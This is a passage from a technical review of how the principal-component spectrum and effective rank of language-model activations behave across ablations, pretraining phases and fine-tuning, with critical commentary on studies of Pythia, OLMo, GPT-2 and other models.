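Text depends on many things that vary at the same time. Shai and colleagues studied a simple version of this by combining the outputs of their five hidden processes into a single token. The training data did not indicate that the token had five parts. Tracking the processes separately takes two dimensions each, or ten in total, while the joint probabilities vary in $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions.

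Early in training, the number of components needed for 95% of the variance dropped below 10, then rose and levelled off at 11. The network therefore seems to have begun with too few dimensions to track all five processes. Networks four times as wide gave similar results, so limited width alone does not explain the small count.

One principal component can mix several processes, so a count of 11 does not show that each process has its own directions. To separate the processes, Shai and colleagues varied one while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the mean for each fixed setting, and ran PCA on what remained. After training, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, but together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions, so they were close to orthogonal, with a little overlap.

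They then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so its beliefs about the five processes become linked, and tracking each process separately loses information. At every noise level, the networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With heavy noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better. The largest components captured the simplest useful description of the data, and the smaller ones that followed were also useful. This is a counterexample to the assumption behind SVCCA that low-variance directions are mostly noise.

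### Removing the top components of large models

Nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so researchers cannot compare a large model's components with a predicted pattern. They can instead remove components and test how the model performs without them. Li and colleagues did this on SciQ, a set of four-choice science exam questions where guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Top 50 removed | Only top 10 kept | Only top 50 kept |
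|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 83.5% | 22.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 86.6% | 85.5% | 85.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 88.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 21.9% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 90.6% | 20.2% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 19.9% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 97.0% | 15.5% | 30.8% |

The largest principal components were neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. Removing the top 10 or even the top 50 changed accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points, and keeping only the top 10 reduced it to about chance or below.

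The results do not fully support Li and colleagues' conclusion that understanding language requires the whole spectrum, since the models did just as well on SciQ without their 50 largest components. The experiment also has no control with random directions. Keeping only ten random directions out of thousands would probably leave a model guessing too, in which case the low scores show only that ten dimensions are too few.

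SciQ can also miss damage from removing a component, because the model only has to rank four answers. If the component raises or lowers all four scores by the same amount, removing it doesn't change the ranking, though the component could still be important for generating text. Li and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and do not specify the layer or the exact procedure.

They also see the result as a reason to measure the full spectrum, for example with effective rank, instead of only the top components. But the result is also a problem for those measures. If the eigenvalues fall with a decay exponent of 2, the top ten components hold about 94% of the variance. Removing them would greatly change the spectrum but might hardly affect accuracy on SciQ.

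In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed the top two principal components of the middle-layer residual stream at the input to every layer and before the final prediction. This raised the loss on ordinary text by 3.4 to 8.2 nats across six GPT-2 and Pythia models, multiplying perplexity by 30 to 3,600. Removing two random directions raised the loss by at most 0.2 nats.

The two experiments differ in what they measured, and probably in how often they removed the components. Wang also set the activations along the deleted directions to zero, which removes their average as well as their variation. In five of the six models, his top two components nearly coincided with the two coordinates that had the largest activations. Sun and colleagues had found that zeroing massive activations ruins a model while fixing them at their average does almost no harm, and the same may be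 true here. A fairer test of whether the variation matters would keep the average:

$$x \rightarrow x - VV^{\top}(x - \bar{x})$$

The columns of $V$ are the components to remove, and $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. Wang took this precaution when he disabled attention heads, noting that zeroing a head exaggerates its importance, but not when he deleted directions.

### Concept directions and the spectrum

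An alternative to deleting components is to choose a concept, find its direction in the activations and check where that direction falls in the spectrum. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, did this for 27 concepts in 17 models from five architecture families. They defined each concept by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as male and female or a verb and its past tense. They ran each word through the model by itself, then averaged the differences in final-layer activations across the pairs to find the concept's direction.

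Acharya and colleagues computed the principal directions of the model's output vectors, which score the possible next tokens, rather than of its activations. They did not centre the vectors first. A high-variance direction in this study is one along which the vocabulary is spread out. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the activations may vary most along quite different directions.

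For a concept vector $v$ and a principal direction $u_i$, the share of the vector along that direction is

$$E_i = \frac{(v^{\top}u_i)^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

They added up these shares, starting from the largest principal direction, until the total reached one half. The directions included in that total held on average 93% of the variance for concept vectors, compared with 76% for random vectors. Concept vectors therefore lie further down the spectrum than random vectors do.

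Some models differed from the average. Two Llama 3.2 models showed practically no difference between concept vectors and random ones. In OLMoE, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks, the concept vectors lay closer to the top than random ones.

Subtracting one word's activation from another's could also by itself produce this avoidance of the top directions, because anything large that the two words share cancels out. Acharya and colleagues therefore also found concept directions with linear classifiers and with sparse autoencoders, and report strong avoidance with both. Their score for this is negative when a vector leans towards the low-variance end, but an uneven spectrum makes it negative for random vectors too. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier directions scored -0.185, barely below the -0.175 for random directions, so the independent evidence is weaker than it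 appears from the very small p-values.

The differences behind the title's claim about syntax are also modest. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise 13 parts of speech from either the top tenth or the bottom tenth of the directions. The top tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and worse in the two Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy was 51% to 64% with either tenth, compared with 78% to 86% with the full activations. Information about syntax is spread over the whole spectrum, with slightly more at the top in most models.

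In a causal test, the researchers split each concept vector into its parts along the top and bottom tenths and added one part at a time to the activations. In three of five models, the top part disrupted text predictions more. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it raised perplexity by 383%, compared with 223% for the bottom part. Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B showed no consistent difference in that direction. The researchers chose which strengths to report after seeing all the results, so the sizes of these effects are less reliable than their direction.

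### Testing the directions separately from the eigenvalues

Park and colleagues proposed in 2024 that concepts are best compared after whitening with the covariance of the output vectors. Acharya and colleagues originally wanted to know whether this would help carry a concept from one language to another. They whitened the vectors of both languages, found the rotation that best aligned them, applied it to a concept vector from the first language and reversed the second language's whitening. They then measured the cosine similarity between the result and the second language's own concept vector.

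Whitening involves both a set of directions and an amount by which to stretch or shrink each one. To test whether the directions matter, they built a fake covariance matrix with the real eigenvalues and random eigenvectors:

$$\Sigma_{\text{fake}} = R\,\Lambda\,R^{\top}$$

Here $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues of the real matrix and $R$ is a random orthogonal matrix. If the real directions are meaningful, whitening with the real matrix should work better than whitening with the fake one.

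Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and fake whitening beat it in 51.0%, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.95).

Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from damping the large directions, whichever they are. But whitening hardly helped with this task. The success rate was 50.3%, about what chance would give, and real whitening improved the cosine by only 0.0009 on average. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the directions matter where whitening does help. The control is still a good one, and most claims about particular principal components would be more convincing with a similar control.

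### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j$$

The directions $d_j$ are called features, $b$ is a constant vector, and the strengths $f_j(x)$ are zero for most features on any given token. PCA gives at most as many components as there are dimensions, all at right angles, and an activation usually has a nonzero value along every one. An autoencoder can have many more features than dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, which is 2,304 dimensions wide, Acharya and colleagues used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features.

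An autoencoder can give a rare concept its own direction, even when PCA would rank that concept low. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 1,000 with a strength of 10. It adds a variance of only about 0.1, so PCA will rank it below any direction with variance 1, even if it determines the model's prediction whenever it appears. Variance still affects what autoencoders learn, because they are trained to reduce the squared error of the reconstructed activations. Leaving out this feature would add only about 0.1 to the average error, so a small autoencoder may miss it too.

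Features do not always match the concepts researchers have in mind. For each of 27 concepts, Acharya and colleagues picked the feature in Gemma 2 2B that best separated the concept's word pairs, and the same feature was the best for five of them.

Sparsity is the wrong assumption for belief states. A network trained on Mess3 has a belief state at every token, and these states lie in a triangle where nearby points stand for similar predictions. PCA recovers this structure from two components, but breaking the triangle into features that are usually off would hide it. Shai and colleagues argue that this contradicts an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that a network would make all its concepts orthogonal if it had enough dimensions. They also suggest that this geometry could explain why some features learned by autoencoders are active on a large share of tokens. They base these claims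 on small networks and did not train autoencoders to test them.

### Averaging before the analysis

PCA can also pick out a chosen property in a large model if researchers first average away everything else. Suppose the activations fall into groups, and we average $n$ independent activations from each group before running PCA. The covariance matrix of the averages is then approximately

$$C_{\text{between}} + \frac{1}{n}\, C_{\text{within}}$$

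where the first term describes how the groups differ and the second how activations vary inside a group. Take one direction with a variance of 1 between groups and 10 within them, and another with no variance between groups and 20 within them. Before averaging, the second direction is larger, by 20 to 11. With 32 activations per group, the first is larger, by 1.31 to 0.63.

Wang used this method to find directions that encode a token's position in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. He fed each model 32 sequences of random tokens and averaged the middle-layer activations at each position across sequences. Because the tokens were random, averaging largely cancelled out their content and left the effect of position. The principal components of these averages are interpretable because of how he prepared the data. PCA on individual activations from ordinary text would not necessarily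 find the same directions.

He then tested whether the models use these directions to copy. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. A model that can copy predicts the second half much better than the first, so the difference in loss measures this ability. Deleting the top two positional components reduced this difference by 32% in Pythia-160m, 88% in Pythia-2.8B and 68% in Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 models store positions in a learned table, so Wang could run PCA on the table directly. Deleting its top two components reduced the difference by 31% in the smallest GPT-2 but only about 2% in the medium and large versions. These larger models can therefore copy almost as well without the two components, even though the components describe position.

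### Components built from reading and writing weights

A direction may matter because many parts of the network read from it or write to it, however much the activations vary along it. Wang built components on this principle. An attention head has three matrices that read from the residual stream (for queries, keys and values) and one that writes to it. For a matrix $X$ and a direction $v$ of length one, the share of the matrix's squared weight along that direction is $\lVert X^{\top}v\rVert^2 / \lVert X\rVert_F^2$. Adding up these shares over all the heads and the embedding and output tables gives $v^{\top} S v$, with

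$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^{\top}}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}$$

The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions that these matrices use most in total. This is the same calculation as PCA, with $S$ in place of the covariance matrix, and it requires no text.

Wang chose two of the ten largest of these components, the ones that carried the most information about position relative to token identity. He needed the averaged activations to make this choice for Pythia, so the method did not rely on weights alone. The table shows how much of the copying ability each deletion removed, with the increase in loss on ordinary text in brackets.

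| Model | Two components from weights | Top two from activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% (+1.6) | 87% (+7.0) |
| GPT-2 medium | 83% (+3.4) | 89% (+7.7) |
| GPT-2 large | 82% (+1.3) | 87% (+3.4) |
| Pythia-160m | 96% (+8.1) | 42% (+3.8) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86% (+9.7) | 78% (+7.2) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90% (+8.6) | 85% (+8.2) |

Except in Pythia-160m, the two methods removed similar amounts of the copying ability. In the GPT-2 models, deleting the weight-based components did much less damage to ordinary text prediction than deleting the activation components, but in the Pythia models it did more. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats, so a model whose loss rises by 8 or 9 nats can hardly predict text at all. Such a model would be expected to lose the ability to copy too, which makes it hard to justify calling these directions critical for copying in particular.

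The size of a weight-based component did not reliably indicate its function either. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two components with the largest eigenvalues removed only 46% of the copying ability, compared with 96% for the two that Wang selected for position.

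## The spectrum during pretraining, 2024-2026

Most of the results so far come from finished models, so they don't show when a spectrum takes its final shape or whether it does so gradually. Two model families, EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo, make this easier to study because their developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The Pythia models differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order.

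### Which layers settle first

In 2017, the SVCCA paper reported that layers near the input of an image network settle before deeper ones. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran each checkpoint on the last batch of training data and used linear CKA to compare every layer with its own final state at step 143,000. They measured what each attention and feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself, which is automatically similar between neighbouring layers.

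In models of every size, earlier layers approached their final state sooner than later ones. Larger models also approached their final state sooner than smaller ones. After 20% of training, the average CKA with the final state in the largest model was 0.8 for feed-forward layers and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. Most of this difference came from the later layers, which in small models reached their final state only near the end of training.

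Bottom-up convergence therefore holds for these transformers, and the evidence is better than that from Saphra and Lopez's two-layer LSTM, where the upper layer settled slightly earlier. But the order in which activations settle doesn't show which layers finish learning first. A layer's activations depend on its own weights and those of every layer below it, so if all the weights kept changing at the same rate, the activations of deeper layers would probably change more. Freezing the lower layers early and checking whether this worsens the loss would be a more direct test.

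The difference between sizes may also come from the learning rate, which peaked about six times higher for the smallest Pythia model than for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Larger updates could keep the smallest model's layers changing for longer, regardless of its capacity. The learning rate also fell towards the end of every run, which makes all layers look more settled by then.

A small model's final state may depend partly on its starting weights. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained copies of models from different starting weights and measured how far their next-token probabilities differed. The copies began with nearly uniform predictions, converged sharply and then diverged sharply. Larger models then slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but small ones never did.

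An early CKA of 0.8 mostly reflects the largest components, so it doesn't rule out large changes in the rest of the spectrum.

### Three phases while the loss falls

Li and colleagues measured the spectrum of last-token activations in the final layer, computing its effective rank and decay exponent at checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models. The two OLMo-2 models had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 4 trillion tokens, while the Pythia models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The input texts were up to 512 tokens long and came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

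The loss fell almost steadily throughout training, but the spectrum changed direction twice:

1. **Collapse.** While the learning rate was still rising, the effective rank dropped rapidly as variance gathered in a few dominant directions. Li and colleagues call this the warm-up phase.
2. **Expansion.** The effective rank then grew two- to threefold and the decay exponent fell, so the variance spread over more directions. They call this the "entropy-seeking" phase.
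3. **Contraction.** Finally the effective rank fell and the exponent rose. The contraction was uneven, because the dominant directions kept their variance while others lost it. They call this the "compression-seeking" phase.

Text generated by the early checkpoints is consistent with a collapse. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model produced repetitive text unrelated to its context after 1,000 steps, but its text was coherent after 920,000 steps.

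The phases appeared in both model families and at every size tested, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one model. Li and colleagues used public models and could not retrain them from new starting weights, so the error bars in the published version come from repeating the measurement on different subsets of text. How much the curves would vary between training runs is unknown.

The sequence can also continue past three phases. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model went through further expansion and contraction. The number of phases therefore depends partly on when training stops. Any curve that goes up and down can be divided into phases, so the number of phases is less informative than the finding that the first few turns come in the same order in different models.

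The learning rate schedule could produce part of this pattern. The collapse occurs while the learning rate is rising, and the contraction occurs later in training, when the rate is falling in both model families. Training two otherwise identical models, one with a longer warm-up and one with a constant learning rate after warm-up, could test this by showing whether the turning points move.

### Short phrases and factual questions

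Li and colleagues also looked for changes in behaviour that coincide with the phases. They compared the predictions of Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters to those of an unbounded n-gram model, which finds the longest ending of the current text that occurs anywhere in the training data and counts which tokens follow it there. If the longest match is "the capital of Australia is" and "Canberra" follows it in 30 of 40 places, the n-gram model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.75.

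They applied both models to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For each question $x$ with correct answer $y$, they multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the two models' results:

$$\text{memorisation} = \rho_s\left(P_{\text{n-gram}}(y \mid x),\; P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

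The score is 1 if the two models rank the answers in the same order by probability, even if the probabilities differ. In 89% of cases the n-gram model's longest match was at most five tokens, so the score mainly measures agreement with the statistics of short phrases.

The memorisation score rose during the expansion, peaked towards its end and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time that score levelled off, so most of its improvement came during the contraction. Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases while the spectrum expands and learn to use longer context while it contracts.

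The first half of this conclusion has better support than the second. The memorisation score does measure agreement with short phrases, but a model could also score well by learning which answers are generally common, without memorising anything word for word.

TriviaQA is a less direct measure of the use of long context. Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it depends on longer context than SciQ does, but answering a trivia question also requires knowing the fact, so the late improvement could come from the model learning more facts. The scoring may also partly explain why the improvement is sudden. If an answer has three tokens and the model must get all of them right, raising the chance of each token from 40% to 80% raises the chance of a correct answer from 6% to 51%. A multiple-choice test such as SciQ would show a more gradual improvement.

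For SciQ, Li and colleagues also computed correlations between accuracy and the two spectral measures across the checkpoints of each model:

| Model | Correlation with decay exponent | Correlation with effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.81 | -0.76 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.67 | -0.71 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.69 | -0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.84 | -0.89 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.84 | -0.84 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.54 | -0.62 |

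All of these correlations are statistically significant by the reported p-values, which are consistent with about 20 checkpoints for each Pythia model. But the usual p-value calculation treats checkpoints as independent, and neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run are not. Any quantity that rises or falls steadily for most of training would correlate strongly with accuracy.

The sign also depends on which checkpoints the calculation includes. Accuracy rose in both phases, so its correlation with effective rank should be positive during the expansion and negative during the contraction. The negative overall correlations suggest that the contraction outweighs the expansion in the sample. In another experiment on fine-tuning OLMo-2-1B, the same researchers say that longer pretraining raises the effective rank, presumably because they used a different range of checkpoints. A low effective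 rank therefore does not always indicate a better checkpoint.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are "primarily correlational". They removed principal components from finished models but did not intervene on the spectrum during training. A future experiment might do so with an added loss term that holds the effective rank steady after the expansion. If TriviaQA accuracy still rose on schedule, the contraction would not be necessary for that improvement.

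### A linear model that expands and contracts

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analysed a much simpler model. It multiplies each input by a matrix to get a short feature vector, multiplies that vector by output weights to get one score per class, and applies a softmax. The classes represent tokens in a vocabulary. The inputs are orthogonal to one another, so learning one example does not directly change the features of another.

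Let $F$ hold the features, with one row per example, and $W$ the output weights, with one column per class. Let $P$ hold the predicted probabilities and $Y$ the correct ones, which are 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. Training with small steps at learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrices at the rates

$$\dot{F} = \eta\,(Y - P)\,W^{\top}, \qquad \dot{W} = \eta\,F^{\top}(Y - P)$$

The difference $Y - P$ is the remaining error. The features and the output weights each grow along directions where the other is already large.

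These equations also imply that $F^{\top}F$ and $WW^{\top}$ change at the same rate. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, so $F$ and $W$ always have the same singular values. Each singular value then follows

$$\dot{\sigma}_i = \eta\, g_i\, \sigma_i, \qquad g_i = u_i^{\top}(Y - P)\,v_i$$

where $u_i$ is the $i$-th singular vector of $F$ over the examples and $v_i$ is the matching singular vector of $W$ over the classes. The factor $g_i$ measures how much of the remaining error direction $i$ could reduce.

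The equation explains why the model learns frequent classes first. At the start, the predictions are spread evenly over many classes, so the error is close to 1 for each example's correct class and close to 0 elsewhere. Take a direction that serves a single class with $n$ examples. The entries of $u_i$ are then $1/\sqrt{n}$ for those examples, and adding up $n$ of them gives

$$g_i \approx \sqrt{n}$$

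A direction for a class with 100 examples therefore starts growing, relative to its size, ten times as fast as one for a class with a single example. This part of the theory fits Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of training runs, in which models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on rare ones.

Li and colleagues emphasise that singular values grow in proportion to their size, which favours directions that are already large. But this alone cannot make the spectrum contract. Suppose two singular values are 2 and 1, which puts 80% of the total squared size in the first direction and gives an effective rank of 1.65. If both double, the gap between them widens, but the shares and the effective rank stay the same. If the first triples while the second only doubles, the first direction's share rises to 90% and the effective rank falls to 1.38. In general,

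$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2} = \eta\,(g_1 - g_2)$$

so a contraction requires the larger direction to have the larger $g$ as well. Whether it does depends on the remaining errors, and here the evidence comes from simulation.

In the simulation, the features of frequent classes separated first, and the singular vectors of $F$ and $W$ aligned. The effective rank then rose as the model became more confident about these classes. Finally, the rare classes began to separate. No spare dimensions were left, so the model encoded them along directions already in use. After about 200 steps, the larger singular value grew faster than the smaller one, which reduced the effective rank.

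### What removes the contraction

Li and colleagues repeated the simulation, changing one condition at a time. When every class had the same number of examples, the effective rank kept rising after the initial phase. It also kept rising when the features had three dimensions for four classes. This removes the bottleneck because four points can all be equally far apart in three dimensions, as the corners of a tetrahedron are.

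They also replaced cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, with squared error. The effective rank then rose steadily and soon levelled off. This difference makes sense because squared error sets finite targets for the scores, and the error vanishes once the model reaches them. Under cross-entropy, a softmax can only approach a probability of 1, so some error always remains and the singular values can keep growing. With unequal class sizes, however, the squared-error model learned only the most frequent classes. It never reached the stage at which rare classes would have to share directions, so this control does not show what would happen at that stage.

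The controls support the claim that unequal frequencies and a shortage of dimensions cause the contraction in the toy model. Language models meet both conditions, since token frequencies are very uneven and a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the final layer has dimensions. But this doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in language models, because the simulation has only a handful of classes and no attention, nonlinear layers or context.

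Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models based on OLMo for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They found little correlation between the effective rank of the final-layer activations and that of the output weights. This conflicts with the toy model's theorem, which requires the two matrices to have identical singular values. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent and matched starting values, so its failure in practice is unsurprising. The mechanism might still hold in a weaker form, but the proof cannot establish that.

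A byte-level language model would be a better test. It reads and predicts single bytes, which have only 256 possible values, so a model 512 dimensions wide has no bottleneck. If the toy model captures the main cause, the byte-level model's effective rank should expand without later contracting.

### The pattern in other training runs

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) provide the most direct replication in *Logic Before Language*, which tests whether a model learns language faster if it first trains on symbolic data. They trained four copies of a 14-layer model with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One copy started from random weights. The other three were first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of artificial bracket languages, algorithmic tasks such as sorting, or formal logical derivations.

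They used the same spectral measures as Li and colleagues, on 15,000 held-out texts, but tracked groups of layers separately. The effective rank rose early in training and fell later, while the decay exponent did the reverse. The timing of the turn and the size of the change varied across layers. This qualifies Li and colleagues' view that the last layer is enough to track the phases, since it may show that a turn occurs but not when it occurs in other layers.

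The replication provides little evidence about the initial collapse, because Cheng, Aletras and Valentino saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps (roughly 400 million tokens). A short collapse could have ended before the first checkpoint.

The copy that started with logic had the lowest effective rank during the contraction. It also did best on a set of 17 simple language tasks:

| Data before the web text | Final perplexity | Accuracy on 17 tasks |
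|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Algorithmic tasks | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Bracket languages | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.07 | 87.4% |

The last two copies predicted text equally well but had different spectra and different skills, so a spectrum can reveal a difference between models that the loss does not. The lower effective rank may not have caused the better accuracy, because the logic data could have produced both. Each row also comes from a single training run, and the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the copies with symbolic training had reached 80%, which favours those copies somewhat.

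*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) found all three phases with a different measurement. It followed Pythia-1.4B on 96 documents and calculated an effective dimension for each document, using the later half of the layers. The typical value dropped sharply, recovered and fell again late in training. Li and colleagues had instead compared the last tokens of different texts, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on that choice. But Pythia-1.4B comes from one of the model families they studied, with the same training data and schedule, so the result is not evidence about whether other training runs behave the same way.

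The first two phases may not require language. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compared two 28-layer models during training on time series (sequences of measurements over time). One started from random weights, with nearly equal variance in every direction. Its effective rank collapsed in almost all layers, and useful directions then expanded. The researchers link these changes to Li and colleagues' phases.

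The other model had already trained on language and began with a much lower effective rank. During training on time series, its average effective rank fell only moderately, dropping somewhat in early and late layers and rising in middle layers. The rapid collapse is therefore probably typical of networks that start from random weights rather than of every new training task.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) used information theory instead of eigenvalues, estimating how much information a model's activations contain about its inputs and about the outputs it has to predict. In a 7-billion-parameter model, information about the outputs first increased, and then information about the inputs fell slowly for most of pretraining. This resembles an expansion followed by a contraction, but a 1-billion-parameter model behaved quite differently, whereas Li and colleagues saw their phases even in models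 with 160 million parameters. The two measures can disagree because activations can lose information about the input without using fewer directions, and their variance can become more concentrated without any loss of information.

### Effective rank and training settings

If the spectrum followed a fixed course, models of the same design should change in similar ways however they were trained. Kulkarni and colleagues tested how much the details of training matter, though mostly for the output weights. They trained 108 models with 4 million to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 8 billion to 128 billion tokens. They varied the batch size (the amount of text in each update), the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay, which keeps weights small. They measured the spectrum with the singular-value version of effective rank.

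Larger batches gave the output weights a higher effective rank, but the loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size. Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank, although the smallest models performed best with weak weight decay. Lowering the learning rate to 10% of its peak, instead of to 1% or zero, kept the effective rank higher but gave a worse loss.

Comparisons between training runs therefore need caution, since two models can differ in effective rank because one used larger batches, even if both have learned the same amount. The effect of the schedule also makes it more plausible that a falling learning rate contributes to the late contraction. However, the last token's activations in the final layer varied much less across settings than the output weights did, so this caution applies less to them. The models were also tiny compared with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2.

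Kulkarni and colleagues found that models trained on more tokens had both a higher effective rank and a lower loss. They compared finished models, not checkpoints of a single run, so the result is compatible with a contraction late in training. They kept the number of updates the same, so models trained on more tokens used larger batches, and the batch size alone could explain the higher effective rank.

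### Small models that get worse

Some small Pythia models become worse at predicting text towards the end of pretraining, a problem known as saturation. Several researchers had attributed it to a low effective rank in the output weights. Diehl Martinez and colleagues looked for a related cause in the weights that write to the residual stream. The effective rank of these weights, as a share of its maximum, was slightly higher in larger models and stabilised early, while in smaller models it kept falling.

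They then checked whether the layers with high-rank weights were the ones that settled early. They turned both properties into yes-or-no labels and computed a correlation that is 1 when the labels always match. For attention layers, it was 1.00 in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.73 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. For feed-forward layers, it was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one.

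The perfect correlation comes from a model with only six layers. Depth could also explain it, because later layers settled later and, in small models, lost more rank in their weights. Diehl Martinez and colleagues stress that their result is correlational and suggest raising the effective rank directly to see whether layers settle faster.

For a closer comparison on saturation, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model to match the configuration of Pythia-14M. The only architectural difference was that the OLMo model applied attention and the feed-forward layer one after the other, while Pythia applies them in parallel. Pythia's loss rose late in training as the effective rank of its output weights dropped sharply. The OLMo model showed neither change.

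A second OLMo model, trained on 8 billion tokens with small batches, ended with a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not rise, so low rank is not enough to cause saturation. Kulkarni and colleagues also say that low rank is not necessary for saturation, but this comparison can't show this because it includes no model that got worse while its effective rank stayed high. They suspect that parallel attention contributes to the problem, and note that the rank fell abruptly in Pythia but gradually in the second OLMo model.

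## Changes after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 2020-2026

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further to perform a task, follow instructions or solve problems. This training changes the model's activations, and researchers have measured how much each layer changes and whether their variance spreads out or becomes more concentrated.

### Fine-tuning BERT-type models

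Like Wu and colleagues, other early researchers found that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), find the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and identify the grammatical links between words (dependency parsing). They took 5,000 tokens, computed the cosine similarity of every pair before and after fine-tuning, and correlated the two sets of similarities.

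Fine-tuning hardly changed the lower layers' activations on Wikipedia text. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a correlation of 0.84 with its original version. Training on SQuAD mainly changed the layers above the seventh, while training on parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards. The changes were much larger on text from the task than on Wikipedia. Freezing experiments gave similar results, with MNLI accuracy dropping significantly only when the freezing reached the last two layers.

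Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, used CKA to compare the layers of fine-tuned models on twelve tasks, looking only at the token whose final vector goes to the classifier. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the layers formed two clusters, an early one that resembled the original model and a late one that did not. The late layers were so similar to one another that some were unnecessary. For example, a RoBERTa model trained to classify Yelp reviews scored 95.5 without its top four layers and 96.1 with them. ELECTRA, which has a different pretraining task, mostly lacked the clusters and did badly when layers were removed.

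CKA may be high among the late layers because they move the classes far apart. The direction between two widely separated classes can hold most of the variance, in which case CKA compares little else. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning increases the distance between examples with different labels while largely preserving the rest of their arrangement.

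Newer models also change most near the output. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found the largest changes in about the last tenth of the layers. They also estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the task, and found that the layers that changed most were generally not the ones that contributed most. The changes may still have been useful, because a component can be essential to a task and need no change if it already works as needed after pretraining.

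### Three stages of post-training

Developers of chat and reasoning models often use several kinds of training in sequence. Li and colleagues, who described the phases of pretraining, also followed the spectrum through three of them:

- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example responses to a set of prompts.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
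- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** lets the model write its own responses and reinforces those that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

Li and colleagues studied Tülu 3.1, a model that Ai2 made by applying supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in that order, to Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank of its activations rose steadily during SFT and DPO, then fell steadily during RLVR. They compare SFT and DPO to the expansion phase of pretraining, and RLVR to the contraction phase.

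Their explanation for the rise during DPO comes from the loss function. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}}, \qquad r = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

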